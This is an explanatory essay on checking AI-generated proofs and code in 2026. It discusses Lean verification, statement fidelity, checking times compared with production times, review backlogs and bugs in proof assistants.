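# When machines produce knowledge faster than people can check it: verification, trust and the comparison with revelation

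## What does checking a result mean, and what puts a result beyond it?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers thin out along the number line. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and released it as about 17 million lines of computer code, which nobody has read. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the checking software, declared their "full confidence" in the proof and said they looked forward to work explaining its new ideas.

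AI systems now produce many proofs and scientific claims, and people often can't judge them by reading because they are too long, too hard or too numerous. Does someone who accepts such a result know it in the way people used to know theorems, or is accepting it closer to accepting a revelation? The answer depends largely on what checking is and on who or what has done it.

Checking, or verification, is any procedure, carried out by a person or a device, that would probably expose a claim if it were false. For example, schoolchildren used to check sums without redoing the addition, by casting out nines. To check 478 + 356 = 834, they would add the digits of each number repeatedly until one digit remained. The digits of 478 give 19, then 10, then 1, and those of 356 give 14, then 5. These results add up to 6, which matches the answer, since the digits of 834 give 15, then 6. This is a check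 because a wrong total such as 824 would have given 5 instead.

Casting out nines is an imperfect check because it misses any error that is a multiple of nine. A wrong total of 843 passes, for example, if it is the right total with two digits swapped. If wrong totals are spread evenly across the possible remainders after division by nine, about one in nine passes. A pass then multiplies the odds that the total is right by nine, and repeating the check on the same figures adds next to nothing. Asking the person who wrote the sum whether he is sure is usually no check, since he would say yes whether the total was right or wrong.

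### Who or what has done the checking

Suppose a bookkeeper finds this sum in her ledger. If she adds the columns herself, she has checked it. If her colleague Maria has added them and tells her the total is right, the bookkeeper is relying on testimony, which means believing something on another person's word. Because she knows who checked the total, she can ask Maria how she did it and how often her totals have been wrong. If she assumes only that "somebody will have checked it", she has no one to ask, and sometimes nobody ever looked at the figure.

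If she instead keys the numbers into a calculator, a device has checked the sum, even if no person has ever added 478 to 356. She relies on the engineers who built the calculator and on having pressed the right keys. Or the total may be a guess that someone pencilled in and forgot, in which case nothing has checked it, though it may still be right.

In practice these situations mix. If Maria used the calculator, the bookkeeper is relying on Maria's word about a device's result, and most people are in the same position with the Riemann Hypothesis. Dozens of people have compiled the code, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own machine checks and posted the scripts so that anyone can repeat them (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Someone who repeats them is relying on a device's check, while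 someone who reads about them in a newspaper is relying on testimony that the check took place. Nobody has personally gone through the whole proof, as the bookkeeper went through her columns.

### Formal proofs and proof assistants

A device can test a proof only if every step is mechanical. About a hundred years ago the mathematician David Hilbert defined a form of proof that meets this condition, and Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, restates the definition. A proof is a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each entry Aᵢ is either an axiom from a list fixed in advance, or follows from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and "if Aⱼ then Aᵢ". With the axioms p, "if p then q" and "if q then r", a proof of r runs as follows:

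1. p (axiom)
2. if p then q (axiom)
3. q (from 1 and 2)
4. if q then r (axiom)
5. r (from 3 and 4)

A formal proof is so complete that a fixed mechanical rule can test each step. In some systems, for example, a clerk with no idea what the letters stand for could test a proof by looking for each line among the axioms or for a pair of earlier lines that it follows from.

Mathematicians do not write this way. Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, knows of no one who has submitted an article that kept strictly to Hilbert's system. An ordinary proof leaves out whatever a trained reader can supply. Formalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematics into the language of a proof-checking program, puts all of that back in. When the company Axiom Math formalised the Stacks Project, a large reference work on algebra and geometry, about 7,654 pages became some 16 million lines, or roughly 2,000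 lines per page, according to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. The work is slow for people. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the Bonn mathematician Floris van Doorn estimates that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes days or weeks, even when all the necessary concepts are already in the computer.

People, and now AI systems, write and test formal proofs in programs called proof assistants. Alpöge used one called Lean, together with Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems. A small part of Lean, the kernel, accepts or rejects each step. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* stresses that the kernel has little in common with a model like Claude, because it applies fixed rules exactly while the model is statistical. So it is less worrying than it sounds that one computer is checking another's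 work, although proof assistants have had bugs too.

A proof can pass a check and still not prove what people think it proves. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, shows how easy it is to misstate the theorem in code. If it is written for all of Lean's "natural numbers", it is false, because they include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The false statement still compiles, although a proof of it would not. Statement fidelity, whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean, therefore needs a separate check.

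For the Riemann Hypothesis, named people had done much of this beforehand. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project for Mathlib that included a formal statement of the hypothesis, so the statement existed before anyone had a proof to check against it. In other cases, the formal statement matches the paper's claim less closely. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, fewer than half of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290 that Xena counts as having code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from section 5. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees "comes with Lean code" could wrongly conclude that a machine has checked the main theorem.

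### Truth, justification and understanding

People often confuse three things: whether a claim is true, whether they are justified in believing it, and whether they understand why it is true. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, it was already true in 1859, and nothing that happened in November 2026 changed that. Mathematicians had widely assumed it for decades, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that they had proved hundreds of results of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …".

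The November release changed the justification for believing the hypothesis. Before it, mathematicians had good reasons to expect the hypothesis to hold but no accepted proof. While others were still testing the code, James Maynard of Oxford said he was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the new proof was correct, according to a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Justification, unlike truth, comes in degrees, and a person can have plenty of it and still be wrong. For example, a bookkeeper can have good reason to trust a careful colleague on the one day that colleague makes a mistake.

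A person can have good reason to believe a result without understanding it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at Toronto, calls the formalised proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and adds that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. A pupil, for example, can be fully justified in casting out nines because a competent teacher taught her the rule and it has always worked for her, even if she has no idea why it works. It works because 10, 100 and 1,000 all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder. A pupil who understands this can also work out that someone counting in base eight should cast out sevens, which she could not do from the rule alone.

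The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of mathematicians' shared values, credits proofs with conferring the highest degree of certainty and imparting understanding. Someone who follows a proof gets both at once, which is perhaps why the two seldom needed separate names. Separating them now helps clarify what critics are objecting to. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand, in the same report that Off the Kuff quotes. His objection is about understanding and would apply even if every line of the proof were sound. Maynard cautioned that one has to make sure the Lean code proves what one wants it to prove, which bears on whether anyone is justified in believing the theorem.

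Official recognition is distinct from all of these. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for resolving the hypothesis, but it requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it awards the prize.

### Four ways past the human checker

People may be unable to check a result because it is too long to read, too hard to follow, one of too many to get through, or too slow or expensive to test in the real world. More people or more time would solve some of these problems but not others.

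Length is the most obvious obstacle to checking a result. Every step of a thousand-digit multiplication is easy, but most people would make a mistake somewhere in the whole calculation. A thousand readers could divide up the 175,187 files of Alpöge's proof, about 175 each, and together read everything, but each would have to rely on the other 999 for the conclusion. A proof is surveyable if one competent person can read and follow it from beginning to end. Extra readers can get a long proof checked, but they can't make it surveyable in this sense.

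A long proof can sometimes be shortened later. Rubinstein records that on 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in a more readable edition. The theorem therefore didn't require most of the original proof's length. But 76,000 lines is still a lot to read, and there is no guarantee that every theorem has a short proof.

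Very long code can also be too much for an ordinary computer to check. When Anthropic asked the writer of Xena to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the writer's own machine ran out of memory. The proof compiled only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic let the writer use temporarily.

Even a ten-line argument can be too difficult for almost everyone to check. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, asked specialists in formalisation to have a computer test one of his proofs, because nobody else knew the field well enough to vouch for it. Spektrum reports that the proof was found correct after half a year. Adding more people helps little in such cases unless they can follow the argument. Allowing more time is more promising, because people learn. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What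 Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts did unpack an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann Hypothesis.

They have barely started on the full hypothesis. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the draft of 22 November reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. According to Techno-Science, Alpöge himself admits that he does not yet understand all the arguments. Nobody knows whether some human could eventually learn to follow any proof that a machine can find.

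Proofs that people write on their own can also take others a long time to absorb. Understanding AI notes that Alessandro Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis without AI, and that mathematicians are still working through it.

Of the four obstacles, sheer number is the easiest to fix. A suitable expert could probably reach a verdict on many of OpenAI's 722 papers. OpenAI's release has already lost three papers to a sign error, according to Xena, and a patient reader can find that kind of mistake. Enough readers or enough time would get the papers checked, provided that new ones do not arrive faster than people deal with the old ones. That condition may not hold. Yates suggests that if AI can generate proofs in huge numbers, producing mathematics may no longer be a significant bottleneck.

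Outside mathematics, even a single short, clear claim can be hard to check. Suppose an AI system proposes a coating that will keep steel bridges free of rust for fifty years. To test this directly, someone has to paint a bridge and wait. More people can paint more bridges, which makes the eventual answer more reliable but doesn't produce it any sooner. Engineers can speed up the corrosion with heat and salt spray, but then they are testing a related claim and trusting that the result carries over to the original one. Waiting will settle the question, though the answer may come too late to be useful. When the obstacle is expense, as with a drug trial that needs thirty thousand patients, more staff and more time help only if somebody pays for them.

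### Reasons that nobody holds

When a person believes a claim she cannot check, her belief usually rests on reasons that other people have and she lacks. This is called epistemic dependence. Maria has the reason for the total because she did the addition, while the bookkeeper has only a reason to trust Maria. Scientists have long accepted a good deal of this dependence. But the definition assumes that other people have the reasons. A reader who traces the 17-million-line proof from the newspaper to the Lean community, and then to the individuals who ran the programs, will find no one who has the whole argument in mind, only a very large file and a record that several programs accepted it.

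The philosopher John Locke used "revelation" to mean a truth that people have not worked out by reason but accept on the credit of a proposer they take to speak for God. People who accept the Riemann Hypothesis on the strength of Alpöge's release have not worked it out by reason either, at least not in their own heads, which is why the comparison with revelation arises. But they have the results of checking programs that anyone with a big enough computer can rerun, and hardly anyone takes Claude to speak for God. These differences may put the two kinds of belief far apart. Or the programs may only shift the credit from one proposer to another, and unchecked claims from an AI system may be much closer to Locke's case than a certified proof is. The question is under what conditions, if any, believing a machine's result is believing a revelation.

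## How long does checking take compared with producing a result?

Before AI systems wrote proofs, mathematicians often needed years to check an important one, sometimes longer than its author took to find it. Since the proofs of 2026, programs have been able to test every step of an enormous argument within days, or even minutes, but people read no faster than before.

### Four proofs by people

According to the four-colour theorem, any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions look different. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it eleven years later. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a new proof after about four years of work. They had reduced the problem to well over a thousand small arrangements of regions, which a computer took about 1,200 hours to work through. The proof also contained hundreds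 of pages of case analysis done by hand, which few people wanted to read. Four mathematicians who tried to check it in the 1990s gave up and wrote a simpler proof, again with a computer's help. Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner finished a formal proof in 2005, 29 years after Appel and Haken's announcement.

The Kepler conjecture, from 1611, is that no way of packing equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales submitted a proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* in 1998, after about six years of work. It consisted of some 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. The journal assigned twelve referees, who reported after about five years that they were 99 percent certain of the proof but could not certify all of it and had no energy left to continue. The *Annals* published the paper in 2005. By then Hales had started work on a formal proof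 to remove the remaining doubt, which he and about twenty collaborators finished in August 2014, eleven years after the referees reported.

In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman posted three papers that proved the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about which three-dimensional spaces are equivalent to a sphere. He had worked on the problem for about seven years, mostly alone. The papers totalled about 70 pages and left out many steps. Three teams of mathematicians checked the proof, largely by writing out the missing steps, and all three had released full accounts by the summer of 2006. One account, by John Morgan and Gang Tian, ran to nearly 500 pages. Neither the proof nor the checking relied on a computer.

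Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proof of the abc conjecture in August 2012, after more than a decade of work. For whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c, the conjecture limits how often c can be much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b and c. His four papers run to over 500 pages and rely on concepts he invented. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with him in Kyoto and concluded that one crucial step, Corollary 3.12, does not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood him. A journal run by his own institute published the papers in 2021, but few specialists elsewhere changed their minds. At the end of 2025 the two sides still disagreed, and Mochizuki had endorsed translating the proof into Lean.

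A proof's length explains little of the difference in checking time. Experts spent more than three years checking Perelman's 70 pages, nearly as long as Hales's referees spent on a far bigger submission. Whether readers could understand the ideas mattered more. Perelman's readers could, so they moved steadily closer to a verdict. Mochizuki's critics and defenders are no closer to agreement after more than a decade.

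### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about ninety years nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed could grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. OpenAI announced on 8 September, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that its AI agents had found a flow with a singularity. This settled one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven prize problems.

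The search had begun a week earlier. On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had resolved two of the prize problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Many copies of the model ran as agents, programs that work on a task by themselves, and sent each other messages. Some groups of agents were told to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others to find a flow that does not. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related question about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other prize problems, gave them that solution and used its coding tool Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started.

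The flow they found is a vortex that spirals inward, growing longer and thinner as its centre speeds up. A smooth outside force drives the fluid, and the total energy stays finite. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours writing a formal proof in Lean and getting the program to accept it. According to OpenAI, the agents had sent 2.7 million messages to reach the result. Reading them all at one minute each, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take a person more than 22 years. Nobody has to read them to check the proof, because its validity depends only on its own steps.

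Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gives the same figures for the agents and the hours, and reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already spent years on a method that stacks infinitely many smooth flows on top of each other. By 2023 they had used it to produce a singularity in a fluid without friction, but only with an outside force that was not smooth. The remaining task was to make the force smooth. The 88 hours therefore cover only the last part of a much longer project.

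The paper that came with the proof is 166 pages long, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. At ten pages a day, a reader would finish it in 17 working days. Two weeks after the release, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians were still struggling to understand it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the text doesn't show which parts are important and which are routine. Few of his colleagues thought the result was wrong, because the Lean code had compiled.

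About two months after the release, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Even someone who had finished by then would have averaged fewer than four pages per working day. A team at Cambridge had also found by then that the Lean proof and the paper do not match, so readers could not rely on the code to confirm that the paper was correct.

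People would have taken far longer than 17 hours to write the formal version. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, uses a 2005 rule of thumb from Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, which allows one 40-hour week for each page of an undergraduate textbook. He assumes that a research article takes 20 times as much effort per page, so the paper's 166 pages would need 166 × 20 × 40 = 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work for one person. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even a factor of 2 would give more than six years. The comparison with 17 hours is loose because OpenAI does not say how many agents shared those hours.

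### The cases side by side

OpenAI's next prize-problem proof took longer to formalise than to find. It is meant to show that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), by the Columbia mathematical physicist Peter Woit, quotes OpenAI's dates. The models produced a proof in ordinary language on 9 September, and OpenAI finished the Lean version 37 days later, on 16 October. The company had set its agents to work on all the open prize problems on 1 September, so the search probably took about eight days.

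The written proof has 1,147 pages and the Lean version about a million lines, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied, though they did not claim to understand the written proof fully. Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI has proved only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes. If he is right, the dates show only how quickly a program can check a theorem, since the prize question is still open.

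Techno-Science reports that Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann Hypothesis took about six weeks. On the day of the release, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* said reviewers would probably need weeks to confirm what the code proved. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed this in about a day.

Some of the programs needed far less time than that. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds and another in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. But a repeat check with Lean's own kernel was still running on 22 November, according to a Russian report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). In December, International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that no journal had yet published a complete account for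 readers.

| Result | Time to produce | Time to check | Who or what checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | about 4 years (to 1976) | 29 years until a formal proof | mathematicians, then a proof assistant |
| Kepler conjecture | about 6 years (to 1998) | about 5 years of refereeing without full certainty; 16 years until a formal proof | twelve referees, then proof assistants |
| Poincaré conjecture | about 7 years (to 2002–2003) | 3 to 4 years | three teams of mathematicians |
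| abc conjecture (claimed) | more than 10 years (to 2012) | no agreed verdict after 13 years | journal referees, who accepted it; outside specialists, who did not |
| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours | 17 hours, including the writing of the Lean code; readers still at work after two months | Lean; specialists |
| Yang–Mills existence | probably about 8 days | 37 days to formalise; physicists satisfied 25 days after that | Lean; five physicists |
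| Riemann Hypothesis | about 6 weeks | about a day; no complete account for readers by December | Lean and other checking programs, with people confirming the statement |

The times in the table do not all measure the same thing. The 17 hours for Navier–Stokes include writing the formal proof, whereas Alpöge released his proof already in Lean, so the single day covers only the testing. The production times for the machine proofs leave out the years people spent building Mathlib and developing the methods the AI systems used. But even the slowest of the three machine cases took 37 days to reach a formal proof, compared with 16 years for Kepler and 29 for the four-colour theorem. Different starting points can't account for a gap of that size. The gap disappears when people have to read the proof themselves. Nobody has yet completely worked through any of the three machine proofs, while Perelman's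 readers finished in under four years.

### How far would more readers help?

When Alpöge announced his proof, he mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, a number he later said was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. As an illustration, one person reading 10 pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 100 years to read 250,000 pages.

The Riemann code is 17.4 million lines long. At 50 lines per page, that is about 347,000 pages, or 139 years of reading at the same pace. But Lean code takes up far more room than ordinary mathematics. At the Stacks Project's ratio of roughly 2,000 lines of code per page of ordinary text, the Riemann code corresponds to about 8,700 pages. If somebody wrote those pages, one person could read them in three and a half years.

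Shortening the proof saves even more time. Luke Sernau's compact version has about 76,000 lines and would take one person a little over seven months to check, at 50 lines a page. All these estimates assume a pace of ten pages a day. Checking would take at least two and a half times as long at the pace of the specialists who worked on Navier–Stokes.

A crowd of readers could in theory finish the 250,000 pages quickly. The job amounts to 25,000 days of reading, so 100 readers would need a year and 25,000 readers a single day. But nobody can start on page 180,000 without knowing the definitions and main results that it uses. Suppose that everyone has to read the same 1,000 pages first, which takes 100 days, and that N readers then divide up the rest. The number of working days is

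T(N) = 100 + 24,900/N

With 100 readers this comes to 349 days, and with 1,000 readers to about 125. No number of readers can bring it below 100 days. There may be few readers to recruit, since Spektrum notes that some areas of mathematics have fewer than a dozen researchers. Twelve readers would need almost nine years.

Dividing up the work also makes the verdict less reliable. If each of 100 readers has a 99 percent chance of judging her own part correctly, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Having two people read every part doubles the reading, but if their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them gets each part right rises to about 99 percent. In practice their mistakes would not be fully independent, because two readers with the same training tend to misjudge the same passages.

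### One result and a stream of results

A field can keep up with new papers even if each one waits a long time for a verdict. A journal that takes two years over every paper can keep up indefinitely, as long as it finishes as many each year as it receives. But if too many papers arrive, most can go unchecked even in a field where any given paper takes only a week to check.

Suppose P results arrive each year and people can check C of them. If P is larger than C, the share checked is C/P. For example, suppose a field receives 1,000 results a year and can check exactly 1,000. If P then doubles every year while C stays the same, the share checked falls to a half after one year, a quarter after two and 1/32, or about 3 percent, after five. Over those five years, 62,000 results arrive and people check 5,000, leaving 57,000 unchecked. Even if nobody produced anything more, the field would need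 57 years to clear the backlog. A shortage of checking capacity therefore eventually causes a long delay for anyone who has to wait in line.

The yearly doubling is an assumption, and mathematics has no good data over time to test it. The calculation does show that a one-off improvement delays the decline only briefly. If C increased tenfold overnight, the share would return to its earlier level after three years and four months. If C grew by 20 percent a year, which is fast for a profession whose members take years to train, the share after five years would be about 8 percent instead of 3.

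Better writing raises C because each result takes fewer hours to check. Business Standard quotes Alpöge admitting that his Lean code is "full of garbage", and Sernau's version shows how much of it a second pass could remove. Readers benefit most if whoever produced the result does this cleanup before releasing it.

Formalisation can raise C much further, but it too has a ceiling. Suppose a referee spends 100 hours on a paper, 95 of them following the steps and 5 working out exactly what the paper claims. If a program takes over the 95 hours, the referee can get through twenty times as many papers. A faster program would not increase that number, because the 5 hours remain. With P doubling every year, production also grows twentyfold in a little over four years, which cancels the gain. After that, the field would need a way to hand over the remaining 5 hours too, for example by having AI systems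 do the reading.

### Software, where both flows have numbers

Programmers have already started doing this, and their records show both how much they produce and how much they check. When a programmer wants to change a company's software, she submits the proposed changes as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews them before they become part of the product. The company's system stores every request and review.

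He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Early users of AI had been unusually productive even before they adopted it, so a simple comparison between users and non-users would have been misleading. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output after starting to use AI with that same person's output before, and used colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months to allow for general trends. Their basic equation is

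log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + β₁·Adoptedᵢₜ + β₂·Postₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests that developer i wrote in month t, and αᵢ accounts for whatever is constant about that developer. Adopted equals 1 in months when the developer uses AI, so β₁ measures the jump that comes with adoption. Post marks the period after the officer's announcement, and ε is whatever the other terms don't explain.

A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising with use, doubling after roughly nine months. With stricter controls for the calendar month, the increase was about one and a half times. The company as a whole came close to its target in April 2026.

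Review did not keep up with output. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent. If human capacity had stayed fixed while output doubled, the human share would have fallen to about 45 percent, so people did review some of the extra output. But they increasingly approved requests without any comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading and others hardly any checking, but all of them count as reviews.

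The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before, and later fixes did not increase either. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people missed. Mistakes may also have remained in the code, since a company only undoes a change after someone notices a problem with it.

He and colleagues note that developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. They also note that the number of pull requests is only a rough measure of productivity, and that the company placed no limits on spending for AI tools, so the results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The comparison with mathematics is also limited, because a program with a few bugs can still be useful and its users will report many of them, whereas a single gap can invalidate a proof.

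A larger dataset supports this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, finds that the number of comments human reviewers make per thousand changed lines has fallen by about half since early 2024. This suggests that people are reading less closely, though the figure would also fall if reviewers wrote the same number of comments on longer pieces of code.

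AI reviewers have not solved the problem so far, judging by a survey and interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). The survey compared how much respondents used or encountered AI review with how much trouble they had with the volume of code to check, and the results do not support the idea that AI review removes that trouble. This correlation can't show whether AI review helps, because the people with the most to review may be the most likely to turn to it, and the interviews suggest that this does happen. One interviewee described using an AI comment to find the relevant code, which he then read himself to "come to my own conclusion".

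## What does a proof-checking program establish, and what is still taken on trust?

Lean checks a formal proof by a calculation that anyone can repeat, whereas a programmer who doubts an AI reviewer's opinion about code has to read the code himself. A successful check establishes that a particular formal statement follows from a particular list of axioms. Someone who concluded from such a check that the Riemann Hypothesis is true would also be trusting, among other things, the people who read the statement and the programs that did the calculation.

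### From a definition to a verdict

These two lines of Lean define even numbers and prove that any whole number added to itself gives one:

```
def IsEven (m : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, m = k + k
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : IsEven (n + n) := ⟨n, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines a number m as even if some number k satisfies m = k + k. `Nat` stands for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and `Prop` for a claim that is true or false. On the second line, everything between the theorem's name and `:=` is the formal statement that n + n is even for every natural number n. The expression at the end is the proof. It supplies n as the value of k, and `rfl` (short for "reflexivity") proves the equation because its two sides are identical.

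Lean handles this code in two stages, which Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes. A large program, the elaborator, translates the author's shorthand into a minimal language. The kernel then checks only the translation, which for this proof is roughly

```
fun n => Exists.intro n (Eq.refl (n + n))
```

The kernel checks the proof from the inside out. The innermost part, `Eq.refl`, is the rule that everything equals itself, and here it proves n + n = n + n. `Exists.intro` is the rule that if a particular number meets a condition, then some number does. The condition is n + n = k + k, and substituting n for k gives the equation just proved. `fun n` means that n was arbitrary, so the conclusion holds for every n. Finally, the kernel replaces `IsEven (n + n)` with its definition and accepts the proof because the definition matches what the steps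 have proved. If the proof had used n + 1 for k, the equation would have been n + n = (n + 1) + (n + 1), and Lean would have reported an error.

An author who has no proof yet can write `sorry` in its place, as overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* does for a sample theorem that 2 = 2. Lean then issues a warning and treats the theorem as an assumption. The command `#print axioms` lists every assumption a theorem depends on, including any forgotten `sorry`, however deep in the code. For the theorem about even numbers, the list is empty.

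### What the verdict leaves open

The kernel would accept the same two lines if the theorem were named `riemann_hypothesis`, because names play no role in the check. In April 2025 Logan (2025) offered the Lean community a formalisation of the Riemann Hypothesis that compiled without `sorry` and asked people to test it or try to break it, but the hypothesis stayed open. A person therefore has to read the formal statement. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a mistake in that statement causes no error message and produces a true theorem about something else.

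Fortunately, the statement is often short even when the proof is enormous. In a list of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics, the conjecture that a certain constant is irrational takes one line. The list also includes the conjecture that the "nontrivial" zeros of the zeta function are simple, meaning that the function's slope is not also zero there. The Lean version also covers the trivial zeros, a difference noted in a comment next to it, along with the fact that the extra cases are already known. A reader who knows the subject can judge in a minute whether such a difference matters, though experts sometimes disagree. For example, mathematicians have debated whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof answers the original prize question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

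The words in the statement have definitions of their own. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version of the Riemann Hypothesis is

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2

Here ζ is the zeta function, s is a complex number and Re(s) is its real part. The negative even numbers are the trivial zeros, which were already known. The zeta function has no finite value at s = 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one and the statement excludes that point. If someone secretly redefined ζ to equal 1 everywhere, it would have no zeros and the statement would be trivially true, but the line on the screen would look the same.

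One safeguard is to compare every definition with the one in the official library. Another is to use the definitions to prove results that nobody doubts. For example, Loeffler and Stoll used theirs to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which implies that infinitely many primes end in 7. A serious mistake in how they defined their functions would probably have made that proof fail.

A statement can also contain hidden hypotheses. Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's chat forum that "inconsistent variables" declared before a theorem can make its proof look convincing. If a file begins by assuming a number x that is both greater and less than zero, every later theorem about x holds, because anything follows from a contradiction.

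Extra axioms are a cruder way to get the same effect, since an author could assume the theorem itself. Rute does not rule them out where an earlier result is too hard to formalise, but he thinks each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Mathlib's theorems rely on at most three. One says that two claims which imply each other are equal. Another lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. The third lets them pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, even if they have no rule for picking. Most mathematicians use all three without comment. In 2019 Mario Carneiro showed that the logic of an earlier version of Lean is consistent if ordinary set theory stays consistent when certain very large infinite sets are assumed to exist. Nobody can prove that condition without further assumptions, so some trust in the axioms always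 remains.

### Bugs, and code that deceives

Proof assistants have contained bugs that let users prove falsehoods. In 2013 Daniel Schepler and Maxime Dénès showed that users of the proof assistant Coq could prove a contradiction if they added the axiom that two claims are equal if each implies the other. Coq's users had believed this axiom was safe. The bug was in the part of Coq that checks whether recursive definitions terminate.

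Isabelle, another proof assistant, could accept a circular definition. A user could introduce a truth value c and a collection T that contained "true" and c, and then define c to mean that T has more than one element. If c is true, then T contains only "true", so c is false. If c is false, then T contains two different values, so c is true. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published this contradiction and a way to prevent it in 2015. In both cases people exposed the bug by constructing a contradiction, not by discovering that a well-known theorem was wrong.

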